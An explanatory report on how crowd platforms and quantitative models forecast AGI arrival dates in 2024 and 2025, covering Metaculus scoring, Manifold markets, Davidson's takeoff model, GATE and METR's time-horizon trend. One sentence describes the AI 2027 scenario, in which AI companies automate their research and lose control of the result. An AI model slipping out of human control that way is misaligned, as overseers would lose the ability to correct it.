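# Crowd and model forecasts of AGI dates in 2024 and 2025: how far they converged and why they still differ

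## What the crowd platforms and the models each forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters don't share a single definition. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will. Some forecasts of its arrival date come from crowd platforms, websites such as Metaculus and Manifold where many people forecast the same question and software combines their answers. Others come from quantitative models, in which a researcher makes assumptions about computing power, research effort or measured AI ability and calculates the arrival year from them.

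In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By 2025, the median had moved to around 2030. The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 when the question had 1,499 forecasters, and traders on Manifold tended to favour similar or earlier years. Several models from 2024 and 2025 also forecast AGI, or something close to it, for the late 2020s or early 2030s. Human judgement and equations fitted to data had therefore produced dates within a few years of each other. Both may reflect something real about AI progress, or they may rest on the same guess.

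A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution over many years. Suppose a forecaster puts 25% on the years up to the end of 2028, 25% on 2029 to 2032, 25% on 2033 to 2044, and 25% on later years. Her cumulative probability of AGI is then 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032, and 75% by the end of 2044. These dates are the lower quartile, median, and upper quartile of her forecast. A median of 2032 means she gives even odds that AGI comes after that year, and she puts only a few percent on 2032 itself. If she moved the last 25% a century later, the mean, or expected year, would rise by 25 years, but the median would not change.

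The April 2030 date is the median of the crowd's forecast. Quoting only the median hides a spread of more than eleven years between the quartiles, October 2026 and April 2038. The crowd also gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199, which has to include the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### How Metaculus forms its prediction

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast, and nobody stakes money. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters want to rank on the accuracy leaderboards and win tournament prizes and medals, but most of all they want to be right, learn something and have fun.

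On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus says it keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the forecast in position n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. It combines the weighted curves into the Community Prediction, which excludes bots by default. If a question had 1,800 forecasts, the newest sixty or so would carry half the total weight. A few dozen people who update their forecasts after striking news can therefore move the crowd date, even if no one else changes theirs.

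Metaculus awards points for accuracy. Its *Scores FAQ* starts with the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a date question, it is the logarithm of the height of her probability curve at the date the event happened. A forecaster gets the best average score by entering what she believes. Metaculus then compares her log score with that of a flat curve (the Baseline score) and with other forecasters' log scores (the Peer score).

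Metaculus's scoring works well for an election but badly for AGI. It averages each score from the opening of a question to its scheduled close, and if the answer comes early, it fills the remaining time with zeros. The general AI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, a forecaster who had centered the sharpest curve the site allows on exactly that date since the first day would finish with a Baseline score just under 10, out of a maximum of 183. The zeros give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs, but they leave very little reward for careful forecasting. The safeguard against stale forecasts also fails on this timescale, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast only after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, which here is almost 18 years.

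The Metaculus Community Prediction ranked in the 99.5th percentile of the ACX forecasting tournament in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, and events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Those tournaments cover short horizons, though, and 80,000 Hours doubts that skill at predicting near-term events carries over to distant, radically novel ones. It also suspects that the people who answer the AGI question are unusually interested in AI.

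The forum essay *Metaculus and medians* makes a different complaint, that forecasters cannot choose how much to stake on a forecast, so an expert counts for no more than someone bluffing. For years Metaculus also ran an aggregate that weighted forecasters by their estimated skill, but it did only slightly better than the ordinary crowd. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the crowd. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024.

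### How a Manifold market sets a price

Manifold users choose how much to bet. They trade shares using a play currency called mana. In January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* noted that users could buy mana with real money but could cash it out only as a donation to charity. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 0.45 mana, a trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to profit from buying, and her purchase pushes the price up. Trading settles when nobody expects a worthwhile profit at the current price, and people read that price as a probability.

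Traders have less incentive to correct a price when the payout is far away. If a share costs 0.90 and is certain to pay 1.00 in ten years, a trader who buys it earns about 1% a year in play money (mana), which she could instead bet on a question that resolves next month. AI Impacts points out that traders also cannot profit from correctly forecasting an event that prevents the payout. Someone who expects early AGI to kill everyone therefore has no reason to bet on an early date.

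The prices can also swing widely. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. One copy of the page showed an expected year of 2031, with total trading at 970,000 mana. A later copy, with trading at 1.1 million mana, showed 2046. Both figures are means, so they are not comparable to a Metaculus median.

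### What each question counts as AGI

Metaculus hosts two AGI questions that people often confuse. The easier one, the weak AGI question, comes from the user Anthony. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single system:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- a score of at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with some common sense;
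- a 75th-percentile result on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, learned well enough to explore all 24 rooms from the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person should find all of this easy. A single system must also be able to do all of it. In the wording that Matuschak reproduces, the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress in the game aloud, so a bundle of specialised programs would fail.

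The general AI question requires a system to pass tests that at least some humans can complete. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus criteria, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of the programming problems in the APPS set on the first attempt. Finally, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. The answer is the date on which someone publicly describes the system, so a system that its developer keeps secret does not count. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it includes the robotics test, but also too loose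 because an AI could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Manifold's yearly markets instead define AGI with a general description and no tests. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* requires an AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and resolves to yes if someone creates and publicly announces one before 1 January 2028. Similar markets cover other years. Together, their prices form a rough cumulative probability curve, although only traders seeking a profit keep the prices consistent with one another.

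How these markets resolve therefore depends largely on who decides. RemNi, the user who created the series, deleted the account while markets were still open, and a commenter on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* proposed letting the Turing-test market settle them. In November 2025 a moderator tied them to a different market, on the specific year of AGI, a rule that did not exist when earlier traders bought their shares. If that market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier year, the corresponding markets in the series do too. If it resolves YES, the moderator wrote on Manifold, "we dig into the nitty gritty".

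A public dashboard of AGI timelines combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, an exchange where traders stake real money, into one distribution and reports its median. It uses the two Metaculus questions above, a third about a long adversarial Turing test, Manifold's *AGI When?*, and a Kalshi market on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. The pooled median is convenient but hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any single milestone. In late 2025, the forecast was October 2027 for the weak AGI question and June 2033 for the general AI question, and a pooled median falls somewhere between such dates. It can also move because one source's rules or traders changed, even when there is no news about AI.

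### Three kinds of model

In a compute-centric model, the modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then projects how fast developers will reach that amount through larger budgets, better chips and better algorithms. The usual unit is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The forecast date for AGI is when projected effective compute reaches the requirement. In newer models, AI speeds up the research along the way, which makes that date earlier. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, an influential early model, based its estimates of the requirement on biology, such as the computation in a human brain. Cotra's median for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, was 2052. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed a range of models and found hers the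 most compelling of those that reason from the details of AI development. The date depends on the inputs, and the approach itself has no bias towards 2030.

Time-horizon extrapolation forecasts AGI from the length of the tasks that AI systems can already complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. The horizon has doubled at a fairly regular pace, so a forecaster can extend the trend until it reaches a day, a month or a year of work. The forecaster also has to choose which length counts as AGI, and that choice can shift the date by years.

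The third kind of model supplies the dates for a written scenario. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, narrates month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. Its timeline models combine the time-horizon trend with estimates of the gap between good test results and useful work, then run the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a spread of dates for a "superhuman coder". According to 80,000 Hours, that forecast gave the milestone roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. A successor, the AI Futures Model, forecasts dates for two further milestones, the Automated Coder and top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). The direct output of such a model is a within-model forecast. The modellers then adjust it for what they left out and publish an all-things-considered forecast,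 using judgment much as a Metaculus user does.

| Forecast | What must exist | Robots needed? | Internal or public systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | One system that passes four short tests | No | Public |
| Metaculus, general AI question | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, exams in knowledge and coding, and an assembly task | Yes | Public |
| Manifold, yearly markets | AI able to do any intellectual task a human can | No | Public |
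| Manifold, *AGI When?* | AI able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test | No | The system need only exist |
| Compute-centric models | AI able to do all or nearly all cognitive work | Usually not | Either; the date marks when the AI becomes feasible |
| Time-horizon extrapolation | AI that completes tasks of a chosen length at a chosen success rate | No | Systems METR can test, mostly public |
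| *AI 2027*, superhuman coder | AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and cheaper | No | Internal systems count |
| AI Futures Model, Automated Coder | AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | No | Internal systems count |
| AI Futures Model, TED-AI | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Internal systems count |

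Two forecasters in this table can name the same year but mean quite different events. For example, one who names 2029 might mean a superhuman coder inside a company, while another means a publicly announced machine that builds model cars.

### Shared evidence and shared assumptions

Even when two forecasts refer to the same milestone, their agreement can be strong or weak evidence that they are right. Two weather forecasters in the same town might both predict frost tonight, one using a physical formula and the other drawing on thirty years of watching the sky. If both start from the reading on the town hall thermometer, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate thermometers. But if the thermometer works, each still has a good reason to expect frost.

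Now suppose both also share the unchecked assumption that the sky will stay clear, as it has all week. If clouds roll in, both will be wrong in the same direction, and their earlier agreement was no evidence of whether clouds would come.

METR's measurements are the closest thing AGI forecasting has to a direct measurement of progress. Modellers use them in their equations, and Metaculus users can read about them in the news. The measured points on a chart are evidence, but extending the line from them to AGI assumes that the trend will continue through tasks much longer than any measured so far.

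Metaculus says crowds do well because individual biases balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The models are not a fully independent check for such a shared bias, because forecasters read the models and modellers can look up the crowd's date.

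## 2024: crowd dates in the early 2030s and compute-centric models

In 2024 the Metaculus crowd expected a weakly general AI system in about 2027 and a general one in about 2032. These figures come from saved copies of the question pages, which are hard to date. One copy of the weak AGI page has 1,523 forecasters and a storage stamp of November 2025, while another has 1,554 forecasters and a stamp of 28 January 2025. The number of forecasters normally only grows, so the copy with 1,523 is almost certainly older and probably shows the crowd's view at some point in 2024. Its weak AGI median of October 2027 can't confirm this, because the median was the same in late 2025. But it also lists July 2032 for the general AI question, which supports the earlier date because that question stood at June 2033 in late 2025.

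| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Date of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | 1,523 | December 2025 | October 2027 | March 2032 | Probably 2024 |
| General AI | Not shown | Not shown | July 2032 | Not shown | Probably 2024 (same copy) |
| Weak AGI | 1,554 | September 2025 | December 2026 | October 2029 | Fairly surely January 2025 |

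The last row may already include the crowd's reaction to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The nearest available lower quartile for the general AI question is also from January 2025, when forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. The crowd had expected AGI much later in October 2022, when Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus median of 2039 from 314 forecasters.

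The older copy also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would follow, and the crowd's answer was 42 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date of October 2027 gives the spring of 2031, more than a year before the same site's date for general AI. This comparison is rough, because medians don't strictly add up and different people answer each question. Still, the gap suggests that the general AI date partly reflects the model-car assembly test, which a superintelligence without good robot hands might fail.

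The copy of Manifold's *AGI When?* that shows an expected year of 2031 is undated, so it is weak evidence of what traders believed in 2024.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

In 2024, one source of a calculated AGI date was the Full Takeoff Model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) mainly estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson had to simulate the whole path to AGI to estimate this, so the model also gives an arrival year. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a public website where visitors can change the inputs, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

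The full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. The report weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the workflow would be profitable and take less than a year. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of every person who does it.

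Davidson's calculation begins with the computation needed to train AGI. His central estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a chip) using 2020 algorithms. He took the probability distribution from Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model and multiplied its compute requirements by ten, because AI that can automate all cognitive work must be more capable than her "transformative AI". He also lowered the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

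Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, or 10³⁶ FLOP rather than 10³². He considered anything from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence is loose, and some of it is close to free association. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it a factor of about 100,000. Human brain size would suggest a smaller gap, a factor of about 100. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, which he extrapolates "heroically" to 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger.

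How fast the world crosses the gap depends on three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute of the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the largest run's share of the world's chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on compute doubles every three years. FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, and software efficiency about every 2.2 years. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add, and effective compute grows about fivefold each year, slowing to about two and a half times once the share of chips reaches its cap. By a rough calculation, crossing the gap would take eight years with no help from AI.

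But AI adds to research input by automating tasks. If it automates a fraction x of them, the researchers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, and if AI only keeps up with them, total research input rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If developers can run far more AI workers than there were researchers, input rises further, until the tasks that still need people limit it. Davidson's best guess for that bottleneck caps the increase at a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks thus multiplies research input by two to eight, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to about 1.95. Rising human investment multiplies it further.

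More research then improves software, with diminishing returns. Davidson fitted the past record with a simple rule:

growth rate of software = 1.25 × growth rate of cumulative research input

If the total research ever done on AI algorithms doubles, software efficiency rises about 2.4 times. Human research spending grows 25% a year, which alone raises software efficiency 31% a year. Automation adds to the research total faster, which improves software and makes the next training run more powerful, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. The model repeats this calculation at each time step. A limited supply of chips slows the loop because researchers need them to test their ideas.

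In the full model, which includes delays that the rough version leaves out, people take about 12 years to cross the gap alone and five years with AI assistance. If the training requirement stays at 10³⁶, a wider gap brings AGI earlier because AI starts speeding up research at a lower level of compute.

### From a training requirement to a year

The core of the method needs only simple arithmetic. The sums that follow are a simplified illustration, not part of any published model, and they leave out AI's help with research.

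GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure that Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) repeats. That is 11 factors of ten short of 10³⁶. Algorithms had improved since 2020, but only by a factor of about two on Davidson's cautious assumption. In his summary, Davidson does a similar calculation with a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives the gap as 7.5 factors of ten. It should be 11.5, which agrees with his other figures.

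*GATE* cites a trend of five factors of ten per decade for training compute, or 0.5 a year, and about 0.4 a year for algorithms. Together, these rates total 0.9 a year and cover 11 factors of ten in just over 12 years, which leads to 2035. Davidson assumed much slower algorithmic progress, a doubling every 2.5 years, or 0.12 factors of ten a year. Using his rate for algorithms moves the date to 2041.

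| Training requirement (FLOP) | Compute growth (factors of ten a year) | Algorithm growth (factors of ten a year) | Years after 2023 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 0.5 | 0.12 | 17.7 | 2041 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12.2 | 2035 |
| 10³⁶ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 2033 |
| 10³³ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 2032 |
| 10³⁹ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 2039 |

A reader who prefers an early date can get one from a modest change to the growth rates, without touching the requirement.

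The second row needs a check against the money available. By 2035 the largest run would use about 10³¹ FLOP of physical compute. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in *GATE*'s cost estimate, costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so doing the whole run in one year would take $10 trillion worth of them. If FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, the cost falls to around $600 billion, just inside Davidson's spending cap of 1% of world output. The straight line can continue much beyond that only if AI has already enlarged the economy or helped to design the chips.

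### The first dates, and the re-run

Davidson's model predicted full automation in 2044 when he used his best guess for every input. He and Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, and threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. The median date was 2043, with a 10% chance of full automation by 2029, a 20% chance by late 2032, and at least a 10% chance that it would not come before 2100.

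Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of general AI by July 2032, while Davidson's simulations gave only about a 20% chance of full cognitive automation by then. So in 2024 the crowd's median date was about a decade earlier than the model's. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and part comes from different definitions, since Davidson's AI must be able to replace everyone who does cognitive work, while the Metaculus system has to pass a set of tests.

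The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later gave a somewhat earlier starting point. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) reports that the Full Takeoff Model predicts AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original settings. The difference probably comes from an optional feature that lets an AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. When Davidson included it, his best-guess date moved about five years earlier, to around 2039.

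According to the same post, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. That would make it as early as the Metaculus crowd's forecast, or earlier. However, the passage doesn't identify who re-ran the model or give the values they entered, so outsiders can't reproduce the result from it.

Davidson's own tests indicate what such a re-run would need. He estimated that more aggressive assumptions about software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years, from 2040 to 2035 at the earliest. An even earlier date would require faster growth in compute and investment, or a lower training requirement. When he centred the distribution for the training requirement on about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median moved to late 2033. Updating several inputs could therefore plausibly move the forecast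 to the early 2030s. A date in the late 2020s would take a larger change, and it deserves less weight than Davidson's documented dates until someone publishes the settings behind it.

### GATE, the economic successor

Davidson called his own investment assumptions "hacky". He had set in advance how quickly spending would rise once investors recognized AI's potential, without asking whether anyone would want to spend that much. Epoch AI's economists and AI researchers addressed this in GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), released in March 2025. In GATE, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Epoch AI describes the core of the model as a feedback loop between investment, computation and automation. AI raises output, and the planner puts some of the extra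 output back into AI.

GATE keeps Davidson's basic link between compute and automation. Its default requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude above its largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Automation begins to spread a little under halfway across that gap, and each further tenfold increase in compute then automates about another 15% of all tasks.

The trade between training and thinking time has its own equation:

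capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The inference multiplier is the extra compute that an AI uses while working on a task, and m measures how much of it developers need to replace training compute. With the default settings (a multiplier of up to 100,000 and m = 2), extra inference compute can replace about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A training run of 10³⁴ FLOP would then be enough for full automation, though the hardest tasks would be very expensive to run.

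For software efficiency S and yearly research spending I, the modellers use this growth equation:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ sets the overall pace, φ (0.32) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and λ (0.14) measures how much extra money helps. At the assumed starting budget of $5 billion, software improves by 70% a year. Once software has improved tenfold, the same budget would produce growth of about 33%, and restoring the original pace would take nearly 200 times the spending, so rapid progress is hard to sustain with money alone.

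GATE also includes costs that the back-of-envelope method ignores. Chips depreciate by 30% a year, and expanding chip production too quickly wastes much of the investment, because new factories take about two years to build. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about how much compute full automation needs, or have it ignore some of the wider benefits of research.

According to the AI Futures Project, GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with its median parameters. That is only two years after the 2024 crowd date, but GATE assumes a planner who spends optimally, which is not how companies behave. Epoch AI acknowledged that the default settings produce some unrealistic predictions, such as immediately assigning 20% of world output to AI investment. The default estimate of actual AI investment is about $200 billion a year, or around 0.2% of world output. GATE also assumes that software alone can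 replace human labour in every task, without robots or other equipment. Both assumptions make 2034 look early, although the high training requirement may push the date later.

### The brain anchor

The main objection to both models is that nobody has measured how much compute AGI needs. Davidson and the GATE team took their central figures from Cotra's work, so GATE is not an independent check on Davidson's number. Cotra considered several biological comparisons, including the computation a brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution performed to produce the brain. Her estimates ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, according to Epoch AI. At a growth rate of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that range would take 31 years.

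The lifetime comparison shows how much guesswork goes into the middle of the range. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra used about fifty times that in training and was not AGI. Requiring 10³⁶ FLOP therefore means assuming that machine learning with 2020 algorithms is about a trillion times less efficient than a human upbringing, a factor that can't be derived from neuroscience.

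*GATE* draws on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve as developers train them with more computation. These patterns support tracking compute, but they don't show how much would be enough for AGI.

The AGI date is less sensitive to the compute requirement than the huge numbers suggest. In Davidson's runs, raising the requirement a millionfold, from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP, moved AGI from 2038 to 2050. The same change moved Cotra's dates from 2043 to 2062. Davidson's shift is smaller because his model includes partial automation, in which AI that falls well short of AGI can still speed up research. That result depends on such AI accelerating research about as much as he assumed. Even then, the 12-year shift is larger than the gap between the crowd's date and his.

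The AI Futures Project defends the approach by citing its track record. In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The group thinks those predictions have held up surprisingly well compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. But that judgement assumes that AGI is close, which is the point in dispute. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, and extrapolates METR's time horizons instead.

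## December 2024 to March 2025: o3, earlier crowd dates and METR's time-horizon trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a "reasoning" model that works through many intermediate steps before answering. On 20 December it announced a stronger successor, o3. By early March 2025 the Metaculus date for weak AGI was about a year earlier than in 2024, and the date for general AI was about two years earlier.

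The most surprising o3 result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles by the researcher François Chollet that test whether an AI can handle a problem unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from a few examples, which people find easy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0% to 5%. o1 scored at most 32%, according to a news report reposted as Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

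The same post contains good reasons for a smaller update. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. Many cheap programs by competition entrants, when combined, could already score 81% on another private set, so a high score doesn't require anything close to general intelligence. At later prices, o3 cost about $26 a puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the expensive one, while a person would do it for about $5. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. OpenAI never released the tested system to the public. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI confirmed to the testers that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

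Chollet argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved these results even with more compute, and that further progress depended on new ideas. Compute-centric models represent new ideas as a fairly smooth gain in software efficiency, so they would not have predicted this jump.

### How far the crowds moved

The median date for weak AGI had already fallen to December 2026 by late January 2025. A later copy of Anthony's question, probably from early March judging by its 1,581 forecasters, shows a median of October 2026 and a lower quartile of September 2025. Since 2024 the upper quartile had moved much further than the median, from March 2032 to May 2029, so the main change was that the crowd gave late dates much less probability.

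The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from July 2032 to about mid-2030 in February 2025, with quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039. The median was April 2030 on 22 February, so the date could vary by a few months within weeks.

The evidence that o3 shifted the median is mainly timing, since a median doesn't show why forecasters changed their dates. Some of the shift may have started with o1. Progress on the question's written tests may also have contributed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had already averaged 88.7% on the MMLU exam, where the question requires 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, against 22.4% for GPT-4. But neither result helps much in predicting when a robot will assemble a model car. Forecasters may have expected better AI to speed up robotics, or they may have been answering a looser question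 about AGI in general.

In the same month, traders on Manifold's yearly markets gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. If the probability rose steadily between those dates, it would pass 25% in the second half of 2026, only a few months before the Metaculus lower quartile, and 50% in spring 2028, about two years before the Metaculus median. The two crowds therefore nearly agreed on the chance of a very early AGI and disagreed mostly about later dates. The Metaculus robot test probably explains some of that disagreement.

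Kalshi and Polymarket, another real-money exchange, had prices of 24% and 27% for an OpenAI announcement of AGI during 2025, well above Manifold's 14% for AGI itself. A company can announce AGI for publicity, so the announcement prices are poor evidence of when AGI will exist.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR published its time-horizon study on 19 March 2025, too late to have caused the crowds' move. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a measure that could compare very weak and very strong AI systems, because developers were reaching the top of each new benchmark faster and faster. They used 170 tasks from three collections:

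- SWAA, 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password;
- HCAST, 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about 30 hours, such as a nine-minute bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation;
- RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each.

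METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to measure how long the tasks take people. It hired professionals averaging about five years' experience for the two collections of longer tasks, and its own staff did the very short ones. On HCAST, METR recorded the professionals' screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, but the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and some gave up on problems they could probably have solved. METR left failed attempts out of the averages, which may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

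The researchers then gave the tasks to 13 AI models (11 according to the study's summary) released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had. A program scored every attempt as a success or a failure, so partial progress on a long task usually counted as a failure.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

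probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

With natural logarithms, the same equation has a simpler form:

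odds of success = (h / t)^β

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and 59 is about four times 15, so β must be close to 1 for this model. Each doubling of task length therefore roughly halves the model's odds of success. On this curve, its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, although METR warns that measuring such high success rates would need far more tasks and nearly error-free scoring.

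METR plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on this scale means exponential growth. The line fitted the data very well. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days), and the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days.

The models released in 2024 gave a much shorter doubling time, 104 days. METR trusted this figure less because it was based on so few models, and the difference was hard to tell from noise. The faster trend also depended on o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were above the long-run line. o1's horizon was 39 minutes, while GPT-4o's was 9 minutes. Metaculus users and METR's researchers were therefore partly responding to the same new models, though each group could have noticed them without the other's work.

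METR's researchers also read through failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. Of GPT-4's 31 failures, 12 involved repeating an action that hadn't worked, compared with 2 of o1's 32. But o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failures. Its longer horizon therefore seems to come partly from better recovery from mistakes, which matters more on longer tasks.

### From a doubling time to a date

Anyone can turn the trend into a forecast with one formula:

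arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the horizon was one hour in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the required horizon is a work-month of 160 hours. Then log₂(160), or about 7.3, doublings remain. At seven months per doubling, they would take 51 months, until May 2029. At 3.5 months per doubling, close to the 2024 rate, they would take until April 2027.

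| Required horizon | Doublings from one hour | Date at 7 months per doubling | Date at 3.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 5.3 | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Work-month (160 hours) | 7.3 | May 2029 | April 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | July 2031 | April 2028 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 16.3 | August 2034 | November 2029 |

The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. If METR had overstated the current horizon by a factor of two, the date would be one doubling, or seven months, later. A factor of ten would make it about two years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the time left until the forecast date would double.

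Kwa and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, counting a work-month as 167 hours. They reran it thousands of times with small changes to the tasks, models, human times and statistical choices. Their central date for AI with a one-month horizon was late 2029, and 80% of the results fell between late 2028 and early 2031. That was a little later than the simple formula's date, mainly because the fitted line passes below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's data point. On the 2024–2025 trend, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028.

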